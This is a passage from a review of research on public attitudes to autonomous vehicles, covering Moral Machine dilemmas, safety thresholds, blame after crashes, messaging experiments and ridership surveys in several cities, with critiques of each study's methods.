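Participants most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people and women. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. None of the six personal traits examined, such as gender, income and religious views, reversed any preference among the 492,921 people who gave details about themselves.

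Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their nine effects and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for the young was much weaker.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, where participants favoured women and fit people more strongly and humans over pets less strongly.

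These clusters broadly match a cultural map that other researchers had drawn from different surveys. That makes them more convincing, since a clustering method will find groups in almost any data. Participants in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status, and those in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers.

### Rare crashes and volunteer samples

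Critics object that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often they occur, and that society needs to agree on a rule in advance even if they are extremely rare. This is a reasonable answer for a regulator, but it doesn't show that moral dilemmas much affect whether people accept the cars. In the June 2026 London poll, the most common concerns were about safety and reliability.

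The dilemmas are also unrealistically certain, since the car in the Moral Machine has full information about who everyone is and exactly who will die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of expectations about AVs, cites research in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this produced the best outcome. People who would sacrifice one person to save five when the outcome is certain may not want software to make that choice based on a guess.

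The Moral Machine's participants were also volunteers, and their huge number doesn't make them representative. Awad and colleagues argue that the data look sound because the differences between countries match known cultural differences. The match does suggest that visitors answered seriously, but if the site attracted keen users of technology everywhere, those differences could look sensible while every national figure was wrong. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word.

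### Forced choices and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered by randomly assigning 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a questionnaire. One version made participants choose which group the car should kill, and the other added the option to treat both groups equally.

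When forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% of participants chose women. In a comparable group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. At least 85.6% of people (87.7% minus the 2.1% who did not choose equality) would therefore save women if forced but would rather the car ignored gender. Bigman and Gray excluded about a fifth of their participants for failing attention checks, which can make random groups less alike, but this could not produce so large a difference.

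In their reply, Awad and colleagues point out that only the first two options mentioned killing. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this objection in a second study of 843 people, in which the third option said the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, and for ignoring social status 84.7%. But for half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording, and 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

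The reply also includes unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number of lives or obeying the law. The result for status contradicts the preference for high-status people that Awad and colleagues had inferred from the same users' choices. They suggest that those choices revealed a bias users would not want a car to act on.

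The sliders are weaker evidence about age. The software estimated each slider's starting position from the user's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. For at least one factor, only a third of users moved the slider. By contrast, about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Both methods indicate that few people want cars to consider gender or status, but they do not establish whether most people want cars to favour children.

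Official guidance can conflict with the Moral Machine's results. A German ethics commission said in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the data to test whether a car behaves morally, and notes that the data were originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Even a perfect survey would only measure what most people want, which could be unfair.

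### How much safer than a human driver?

Ordinary safety affects far more trips than moral dilemmas do. In a study reported by Claims Journal (2018), researchers concluded that the public would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which equals a 75% to 80% reduction in risk.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, compared the safety standards people set for machines and for humans. In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,745 Americans to imagine a ride-hailing trip either in a self-driving car or with a human driver whose safety record the company had measured. Participants set the lowest level of safety they would accept, on a scale from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

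In a later study, 1,925 people used a scale to indicate what percentage of drivers a self-driving car or a human driver had to outperform. On average, they required 79% for the car and 68% for the human. The test statistics imply a gap of about half a standard deviation, so people held the car to a higher standard. Still, 68% is already well above average, so much of the demand for safety would exist even if a human were driving.

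British respondents seemed less demanding. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, Suraci reports on a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities, which was studying how safety messages affect acceptance.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Willing to use the AV |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
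| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of the British respondents would use a vehicle that was "slightly safer," while only 11% of the Americans would accept one that was 10% safer. The countries may differ, but differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. The British question compared the vehicle with a competent and careful driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. On a slider from 0 to 100, 10 also looks like a very low standard, whereas "slightly safer" sounds like an improvement. There is strong evidence that people want AVs to be safer than human drivers, but no reliable estimate of how much safer.

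### Why thinking oneself a good driver raises the standard

Most drivers believe they are safer than average. In the first American study, participants estimated what share of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

Suppose the average driver has 100 crashes over some long distance, and an AV that is 10% safer has 90. An average driver would reduce her risk by switching to the AV. But if she believes she drives 66% more safely than average, she expects to have only 34 crashes, and the AV would seem to her more than two and a half times as dangerous as driving herself. It would have to eliminate more than 66% of crashes before she saw any safety benefit. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* makes the same point: a car slightly better than average appeals only to people who don't think they are much better than average.

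Some of these drivers may be right that they are safer than average. If nine drivers have five crashes each and a tenth has 55, the average is ten, and nine of the ten drivers are twice as safe as the average. But no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. When Shariff and colleagues asked a second sample of 896 Americans to rank themselves, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which means many must have been overconfident.

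People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars. To test whether the high self-ratings caused the higher demands, Shariff and colleagues told a random half of the 1,925 participants in their third study that most people overestimate their abilities, including their driving. This lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from 73 to 61 on average. It also lowered the standard they set for a human driver by about half a standard deviation, but the standard for a self-driving car fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance.

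Even if the arithmetic of overconfidence is correct, it may therefore explain little of the demand for safer machines. People who think highly of their own driving may also enjoy it more or dislike giving up control, and teaching them about overconfidence wouldn't change either. People who don't drive can't compare a machine's driving with their own. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed AVs more favourably than regular drivers did.

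### Blame after a crash

Blame is an ethical judgement as well as a legal one. To test whether people judge machines more harshly than humans, researchers can describe the same crash with either a human or a machine in control. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) reports three such experiments. The scenarios involved manoeuvres that drivers sometimes make at their own discretion, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass.

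Participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted them less. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. People may think that a human who breaks a rule in an emergency is using judgement, but that a car that does so is following a decision its maker made in advance.

Other research mostly agrees that people blame driverless cars more, but there are exceptions, including two earlier papers that Zhang and colleagues list among their own. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 paper on blame for the actions of people and property, notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than humans for similar accidents but tend to blame other artificial agents less. People hold AVs to a higher safety standard, which could explain the difference.

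The results change when a human and a machine share control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked participants to rate blame and responsibility for crashes that killed a pedestrian. In some crashes, the main driver steered wrongly and the backup driver failed to step in. The table shows the average rating, out of 100, that participants gave the machine or its maker.

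| Main driver | Backup driver | First study (786 people) | Second study (382 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | – | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | – |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The machine made the same error in the second and third rows, but received 11 points less blame when its backup was human. In both studies, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine sharing control. The gap was under 3 points in the largest study (2,000 participants), so its direction is better established than its size. When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

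Awad and Levine worry that juries who think this way would let makers of faulty systems off too lightly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds to this concern, because its participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of partly automated cars with the opposite result. Participants may have reacted to how clearly each story showed a human mistake, as the scenarios in the table left no doubt that the human had failed to act.

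In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants assigned blame for crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian. Full automation shifted blame from the user to the manufacturer and the government, leaving little on the user and a great deal on the other two. Participants blamed the government more when the crash was more severe.

A person with a professional duty may find it harder to avoid blame. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one Japanese fire station about ambulances that would drive themselves. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 held the crew on board most responsible, while eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. Such a small, specialised sample provides little evidence about public attitudes, but the result raises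 the possibility that staff on a driverless bus would be blamed for its errors, even though passengers might find their presence reassuring.

### A message about social benefits

If safety claims don't easily change minds, describing who would benefit might work better. Ehsani, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this idea on 2,265 US adults from a probability-based panel in May and June 2022. They first asked whether respondents would support or oppose fully automated self-driving cars on their community's streets. Respondents then read that such cars could make trips very affordable, which could allow free or very cheap rides for older people who can't drive, people on low incomes and people with impaired vision. The researchers asked about support again for each group.

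| Question | Support | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 26.4% | – |
| If widely used to transport older adults | 49.7% | +23.3 |
| If widely used to transport people on low incomes | 50.5% | +24.1 |
| If widely used to transport people with impaired vision | 54.3% | +27.9 |

These shifts are very large for a message of a few sentences. By comparison, one-sided arguments about police number-plate readers moved policy preferences by 3 to 4 points. Ehsani and colleagues conclude that giving priority to people who most need transport could win AVs widespread public support.

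Their study had no randomised control group. Everyone answered the first question, read the same message and then answered the new questions, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of asking again. Respondents could easily guess that the message was meant to make them more favourable, and some may have answered accordingly. Refusing to support rides for blind people may also feel unkind, even to someone who still thinks the cars are dangerous.

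The questions also changed. The first was about self-driving cars in general, while the later ones had respondents assume that the cars were already widely helping a particular group. A person could answer no to the first and yes to the others without changing any belief. The survey is therefore good evidence that people prefer a service with social benefits to one without, but much weaker evidence that hearing about those benefits makes people favour the robotaxis that companies actually run.

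Many respondents probably already knew about the benefits, since most Americans in Pew's 2021 survey expected driverless cars to help older and disabled people. The promise of free or very cheap rides may have been new to them, but Ehsani and colleagues did not ask whether respondents believed it.

Ehsani and colleagues do not report a later follow-up, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted until the next day or the next widely reported crash. A better test would randomly give half the respondents the message and the other half an unrelated text, then ask both groups the original question. Asking it again a month later, in a survey that did not mention the message, would show whether opinions had really changed. Researchers could also offer everyone a free robotaxi ride and record who took it.

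Suraci reports that, in a February 2025 survey, support for the widespread introduction of AVs in the UK almost doubled when respondents were asked to assume that AVs would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. A real safety campaign would have to convince people that AVs would bring that reduction.

### Videos about risk in Japan and Israel

Information can also make people more aware of danger. Khan, Fujiwara and colleagues (2022) ran online surveys in Japan in 2017 and Israel in 2021 for *Risk Perceptions and Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, and showed each group of participants a different introductory video. The videos presented various combinations of three risks: system errors, outside interference such as hacking, and the vehicle's inability to cope with unexpected events. Participants then rated AVs alongside familiar technologies and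 activities, including smoking, flying and handguns.

Khan and colleagues found that people's perception of risk had two main dimensions, unfamiliarity and dread. Dread is a gut feeling of alarm that can be strong even when the probability of harm is low. Participants saw AVs as highly unfamiliar but only moderately dreadful. After the videos, unfamiliarity had less influence on their judgements and dread had more, particularly dread of risks that people create, such as hacking. Khan and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers and policymakers to concentrate on reducing these risks instead of making the public more familiar with AVs.

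This finding is about which feelings predicted acceptance, and it doesn't mean that the videos changed overall acceptance of the vehicles. The videos were also about things going wrong, so they may have drawn attention to dread when a film of an uneventful journey would not.

Israelis perceived more risk from AVs than the Japanese did, but they also expected more benefit and were willing to accept more risk. The Japanese wanted a larger improvement in safety before they would accept the vehicles. People can therefore see a technology as dangerous and still accept it. However, the national comparison is less reliable than the comparison between videos, partly because the surveys were four years apart and the fatal Uber crash happened in between.

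## Evidence from places where driverless vehicles operate

In some cities, people can ride in driverless vehicles or have to share the street with them, whereas participants in experiments usually judge a vehicle they have only read about or seen on a screen. People who have ridden in one are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't, but much of the gap may exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to ride. Small before-and-after studies suggest that a smooth first trip raises trust and that abrupt braking can reduce it.

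### Who has ridden

In the Transportation Heartbeat survey of early 2026, 7% of US adults said they had ridden in an AV. Batur and Pendyala found large differences between groups.

| Group | Have ridden | Comparison group | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-income households | 12.6% | Lowest-income households | 3.4% |
| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |
| Aged 25–44 | 12.8% | Aged 65 or over | 1.1% |
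| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |

The income gap has been linked to the price of rides and to companies' choice of richer urban markets, and the gender gap to differences in how much men and women use ride-hailing generally. Most Americans expect driverless cars to help older people live more independently, but hardly any older people have ridden in one.

The true number of riders may be lower than surveys suggest. Estimates of the share of US adults who have ridden in a driverless vehicle range from 5% in Pew's February 2026 poll to about 10% in an October 2025 Gallup poll, reported by UPI. Even 5% is about 13 million people. Waymo provided about 14 million trips in California's first thousand days of commercial robotaxi service, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. Counting trips in other states and passengers who rode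 together would raise the number of riders, but counting repeat customers only once would lower it. Some respondents may have counted a ride in a car with driver assistance.

### Riders and everyone else

About 72% of riders in the Heartbeat survey would feel comfortable riding alone in an AV, compared with 21% of other people. Combining the two groups gives

0.07 × 72% + 0.93 × 21% = 5.0% + 19.5% = 24.5%,

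which matches the national figure of 24.7% apart from rounding.

The survey would have produced the same figures if riding had no effect on comfort and people who were already comfortable were more likely to try an AV. Comfortable riders make up 5.0% of all adults, or about 20% of everyone who is comfortable. Riders who aren't comfortable make up 2.0% of all adults, or about 3% of everyone who isn't comfortable.

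At the other extreme, if riders were no more comfortable than anyone else before they rode, the trip would have raised the comfortable share among them from 21% to 72%. Because riders are so few, this would have raised the national figure by less than 4 percentage points. A single survey can't show where the actual effect falls between these extremes.

Pew's poll shows a similar pattern with a stricter measure. Bishop reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Self-selection alone could produce this gap if about 29% of people who were already extremely or very comfortable with the idea, and 3% of everyone else, had ridden in one.

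In the Heartbeat survey, riders were also about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, to support public investment in it and to say they would cross the street in front of a self-driving car. But riders were just as likely as others to want manual control in an emergency and to want communities to have a say in how AI is used.

### Testing the effect of a ride

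In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people the same questions before and after their first ride in an AV, a 40-minute trip through Guangzhou, China, in a driverless taxi run by Pony.ai. Because the same people answered both times, pre-existing differences between riders and non-riders can't explain the results. Trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for the service increased significantly only among men.

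The study had no control group, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Two experimenters rode with each participant, and every trip went smoothly. Some of the wording also changed, from "I would feel safe" before the ride to "I felt safe" after it. Part of the increase may therefore mean only that this trip went well. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) also found that attitudes improved after a test ride, but their 27 participants rode in a Level 2 car, not a driverless one.

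*Before and after riding*, a study of automated shuttles, found that an unsatisfactory trip could also worsen participants' attitudes. Their views on sharing the street with a shuttle, as drivers or pedestrians, worsened more than their views on riding in one. Someone who has felt a shuttle brake abruptly may worry about driving behind one.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by offering free rides to a random half of a sample. They would later compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, including people who ignored it, because those who accept are probably keener to begin with. If the offer affects comfort only by getting people to ride, the average effect on those who ride because of it is

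(comfort with offer − comfort without) ÷ (riding rate with offer − riding rate without).

Suppose 1,000 people are offered a robotaxi ride and 1,000 are not. In the first group, 60% take a ride and 31% later say they are comfortable with robotaxis. In the second, 5% take a ride and 25% say they are comfortable. The offer therefore raises ridership by 55 percentage points and comfort by 6, so the estimated effect of riding on comfort is 6 ÷ 0.55, or about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. No published study appears to have tested robotaxis this way.

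Because robotaxis reach cities at different times, researchers can also compare a city where they have launched with a similar city still waiting for them. If the share of residents comfortable with robotaxis rises from 24% to 30% in the first city and from 24% to 27% in the second, the launch may account for 3 of the 6 percentage points gained in the first. This estimate covers all residents, including those who see the cars but don't ride in them, but it assumes that opinion in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

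InsideEVs' *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that people in cities with Waymo are more likely than others to accept autonomous vehicles. A comparison at one point in time is much weaker evidence of the cars' effect than one that tracks attitudes over time. Living with the cars may have made residents more accepting, or Waymo may have chosen cities where people were already more accepting.

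Some recent surveys could serve as baselines for studying how attitudes change after a driverless service launches. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that in August, as Waymo prepared to carry passengers in Denver without a driver, 58% of the Denver voters polled said they were unlikely to ride, 32% said they were likely to and 10% said they already had. In the Furttal region of Switzerland, ITAS, a German research institute, has been surveying about 18,000 residents while the automated vehicles still run without passengers. Repeating either survey after the launch, ideally alongside one in a similar place without the service, would show much more than a new national poll.

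### Los Angeles

USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* reports a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026. Although Waymo had been open to the public there since November 2024, only 5% had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Residents under 40 and those with a bachelor's degree were more likely to have used the autonomous service, even after the researchers accounted for household income.

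The table shows the share of residents who rated each way of travelling as safe or very safe.

| Mode | Safe from accidents or injuries | Safe from harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Private vehicle | 27% | Highest, figure not given |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Ride-hailing with a driver | 12% | 17% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9% | 23% |

The difference in accident ratings between the two kinds of ride-hailing could be due to chance. Women account for almost all of the difference in ratings for harassment and crime. 21% of women considered autonomous ride-hailing safe from these risks and 13% considered services with a driver safe, compared with 25% and 23% of men. Respondents in the earlier survey in India and China expected more crime without a driver, but they were imagining trips shared with strangers.

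The low accident ratings contrast with the robotaxis' record. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of four cities, including Los Angeles, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The study counted only collisions serious enough that police would normally respond. Survey respondents could not have known these results, which came out later. They may also have worried about how other drivers would behave around a robotaxi.

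Low ridership doesn't necessarily mean that residents have rejected the service. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* notes that Waymo did not serve any major airport, the San Fernando or San Gabriel valleys, or most of the rest of the county. Also, 91% of residents travelled in private vehicles. LABarometer (2026), which runs the survey, also found that the share using conventional ride-hailing had fallen from 32% to 28%, and its director wonders whether Waymo is responsible. Because the project uses a standing panel, researchers could check whether the same people switched from Uber to Waymo. They could also compare neighbourhoods before and after Waymo expands into them.

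### Texas

FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey by Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US). In Austin, 36% of respondents considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. FOX 4 gives no sample size, so the gap between Dallas and Houston may be due to chance. Many of the questions were about tougher regulation, and their wording may have encouraged support for it. In each city, 80% to 83% of respondents wanted companies to report all collisions to the government.

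Austin had the highest safety rating but also the most opposition to Tesla's Robotaxi service. In Austin, 73% said Tesla should not operate the service until it could show it was safe, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. Seeing several companies' cars on the street may have led Austin residents to distinguish between the companies. Austin also has an unusually well-educated population, which could explain its higher safety rating even if exposure had no effect.

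News of local incidents doesn't easily explain the ranking, though it may have influenced opinion. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo that tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March and another vehicle that drove into floodwater in April. Austin's service had received dozens of complaints about stalling, speeding and crashes, yet residents there were more likely to consider the vehicles safe.

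### Cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh

Companies have tested AVs on Pittsburgh's streets since 2016. BikePGH, a local cycling and walking charity, surveyed 321 of its donor-members about AVs in 2017 and 796 people, including non-members, in 2019. Any change in opinion between the surveys could therefore be due to the change in who took part.

Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed the 726 complete responses from 2019. Respondents rated how safe they felt sharing the road with each type of vehicle, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Adding up the published counts gives these results:

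| Vehicle | Safe (4 or 5) | Middle (3) | Unsafe (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Human-driven | 17% | 45% | 38% |

These results look far more favorable to AVs than those of the Heartbeat survey, in which only 22% of Americans were comfortable walking or cycling near one. The Pittsburgh respondents were volunteers, and half were BikePGH members, who may have had more bad experiences with human drivers than most people. The test cars also normally had staff on board. Still, people who feel uneasy about an AV might feel more uneasy about an ordinary car.

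The survey also asked how the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 had changed respondents' opinions about sharing the road with AVs. About 36% said their opinion had become more negative, 61% reported no change and 3% said it had become more positive. Having cycled near an AV seems to have made little difference, as the published counts show a negative change among 36% of those who had done so and 38% of those who had not. But respondents were recalling their change of opinion about a year later, and some who had always disliked AVs may have said the crash worsened their opinion. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha conclude that positive information can offset the effect of such news, although the survey did not test this by giving respondents positive information.

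Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that in every age group, Pittsburgh residents who had cycled near AVs rated them as safer than others did. This evidence is probably not independent of the BikePGH survey. Bedekar describes a 2021 city survey with over 1,200 respondents, but a table of the results covers only 787, close to BikePGH's 796, and the questions appear to be the same.

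### Shuttle pilots

Automated shuttles have carried passengers in many towns, usually at low speed and with an employee aboard. Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues (2021), in *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport*, surveyed passengers in Kongsberg, Helsinki, Tallinn and Gdańsk between 2017 and 2019. More than 15,000 people rode for free, and just over 800 answered the questionnaire. Respondents rated safety and security very positively, but they had chosen both to ride and to respond, so their views may not represent those of the wider public.

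Having staff aboard limits what these pilots can show about driverless buses. Bellone and colleagues cite a Philadelphia survey of about 900 university students and staff, in which more than two-thirds said they would take a driverless bus with an operator aboard, but only 13% would take one without. The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?* describes a Rhode Island pilot in which riders could not always tell how often the attendant had to take over. Passengers who praised a smooth trip may therefore have been responding partly to the attendant's driving.

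Surveys of residents are not limited to people who chose to ride. A Swiss survey covered Neuhausen, where an automated bus was running, and two other towns. About 55% of the 1,408 respondents supported pilot tests in Switzerland and 20% opposed them, according to Greater Zurich Area, a business promotion agency. *Public Opinion on Route 12*, the research report on the survey, adds that a large majority in Neuhausen supported the local test. Residents there were well informed about the test, mainly through the local newspaper, so they could form an opinion without riding the bus.

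Acceptance doesn't guarantee that people will use a service. polisMOBILITY's *Autonomous and connected driving in public transport* describes an automated minibus in Alt-Tegel, Berlin. Researchers found no fundamental problem with public acceptance, yet few people used the service in everyday life. People may accept a slow minibus on a short route but not use it because it doesn't go where they want to go.

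### Autonomous taxis in Wuhan

In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) studied travellers in Wuhan, China, where Baidu's Apollo service runs driverless taxis at scale. They distributed questionnaires at more than 40 pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and ran an online survey in March 2025. They kept 336 of the 432 responses after removing those completed in under seven minutes.

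About 66% of respondents agreed that autonomous taxis were safe, and 59% planned to use them regularly. Recruiting at taxi stops probably made the sample more favourable to the taxis than the city as a whole. Conventional ride-hailing drivers were also reluctant to take part because they saw the taxis as competitors. About 20% of them responded, compared with 50% of other people approached.

Only 60% of the respondents had ridden in one of the taxis, although the abstract calls the sample "actual users." The main outcome was also a stated choice, in which respondents ranked a robotaxi, an ordinary taxi, public transport and a private car for ten trips with realistic prices and travel times. About half ranked the robotaxi first for at least five trips. These rankings are more informative than answers about an imaginary service, but they don't record what people did.

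Price seems to matter. Cai and Wang put the service's subsidised fares at about a third of ordinary taxi fares, and only 36% of respondents said they would continue using it frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis. They concluded from a structural equation model that "cost sensitivity" was the strongest predictor of choosing a robotaxi. But its coefficient of 0.79 had a test statistic of 0.44, far below the usual threshold of about 2, so the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. The label is also misleading. The statement most closely tied to this factor is the one about continuing at higher fares, so a high score suggests less sensitivity to cost.

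Even in this favourable sample, 77% thought that legislation and oversight needed strengthening. Interviewees in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) trusted robotaxis partly because they trusted government regulation. They also trusted the cars more after repeated good rides and less in bad weather.

### Ridership, complaints and local opposition

Trip counts show what people do, which may differ from what they say they would do. The journalist Lorinc reports that Waymo's weekly trips rose from 25,000 in 2024 to almost 300,000 in March 2026. This is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many people ride or how many return. For example, 300,000 trips could come from 300,000 people riding once or 100,000 people riding three times. Operators could publish the share of first-time customers who ride again within a month, which would measure satisfaction better than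 total trips.

Complaints are mainly evidence of how the cars affect people outside them. Mission Local's *Autonomous vehicles threaten to worsen congestion, experts say* (2023) reports that by that August the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 cases of AVs straying into fire and emergency scenes. Bloomberg Law's *Outgoing SF Transit Chief Reflects on Robotaxi Policy Lessons* (2025) describes residents who celebrate the cars and others who complain that they block traffic. A rise in complaints could reflect a larger fleet, so researchers would need to compare complaints per mile over time.

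Vandalism is even harder to interpret as public opinion, because a few people can destroy a car whatever their neighbours think of it. Protesters burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025, but they were demonstrating against immigration raids.

Some local opposition is about regulation more than the technology. San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA, 2025) criticised California's rules for lacking transparency and performance standards, but proposed that companies earn wider permits in stages rather than face a ban. In Illinois, interested groups have polled people before a launch. Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026) covers polls from a motorcyclists' organisation and a union that represents drivers. In one, 61% of people in suburban Cook County viewed driverless taxis unfavourably. Across that poll's whole sample, the share with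 a very unfavourable view rose from 22% to 35% after respondents heard about proposed safety reforms based on problems with Waymo's cars. The increase shows how people react to one side of the argument, and may be weak evidence of their settled opinion.

### Growing ridership and majority unease

Ridership can grow rapidly without any change in majority opinion, because it starts from a tiny base. Even if each of Waymo's 300,000 weekly trips carried a different adult, the passengers would make up about 0.1% of US adults. About a quarter of adults, or more than 60 million people, already say they would be comfortable riding alone. Companies expanding into new cities can find many more customers among these people without persuading anyone else.

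Polls also count each adult once, while trip counts include a daily commuter hundreds of times a year and leave out people who refuse to ride. Some passengers may be uneasy but ride because the trip is cheap or they prefer not to be alone with a driver. In the Heartbeat survey, 28% of people who had ridden in an AV did not say they would be comfortable riding alone in one.

People can also expect the technology to spread without trusting it more. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% in 2018 to 31% in 2025, while the share who considered them the safest option fell from 18% to 13%. Many of the people who don't trust the cars will never be counted in ridership figures, although they may encounter the cars every day as pedestrians.
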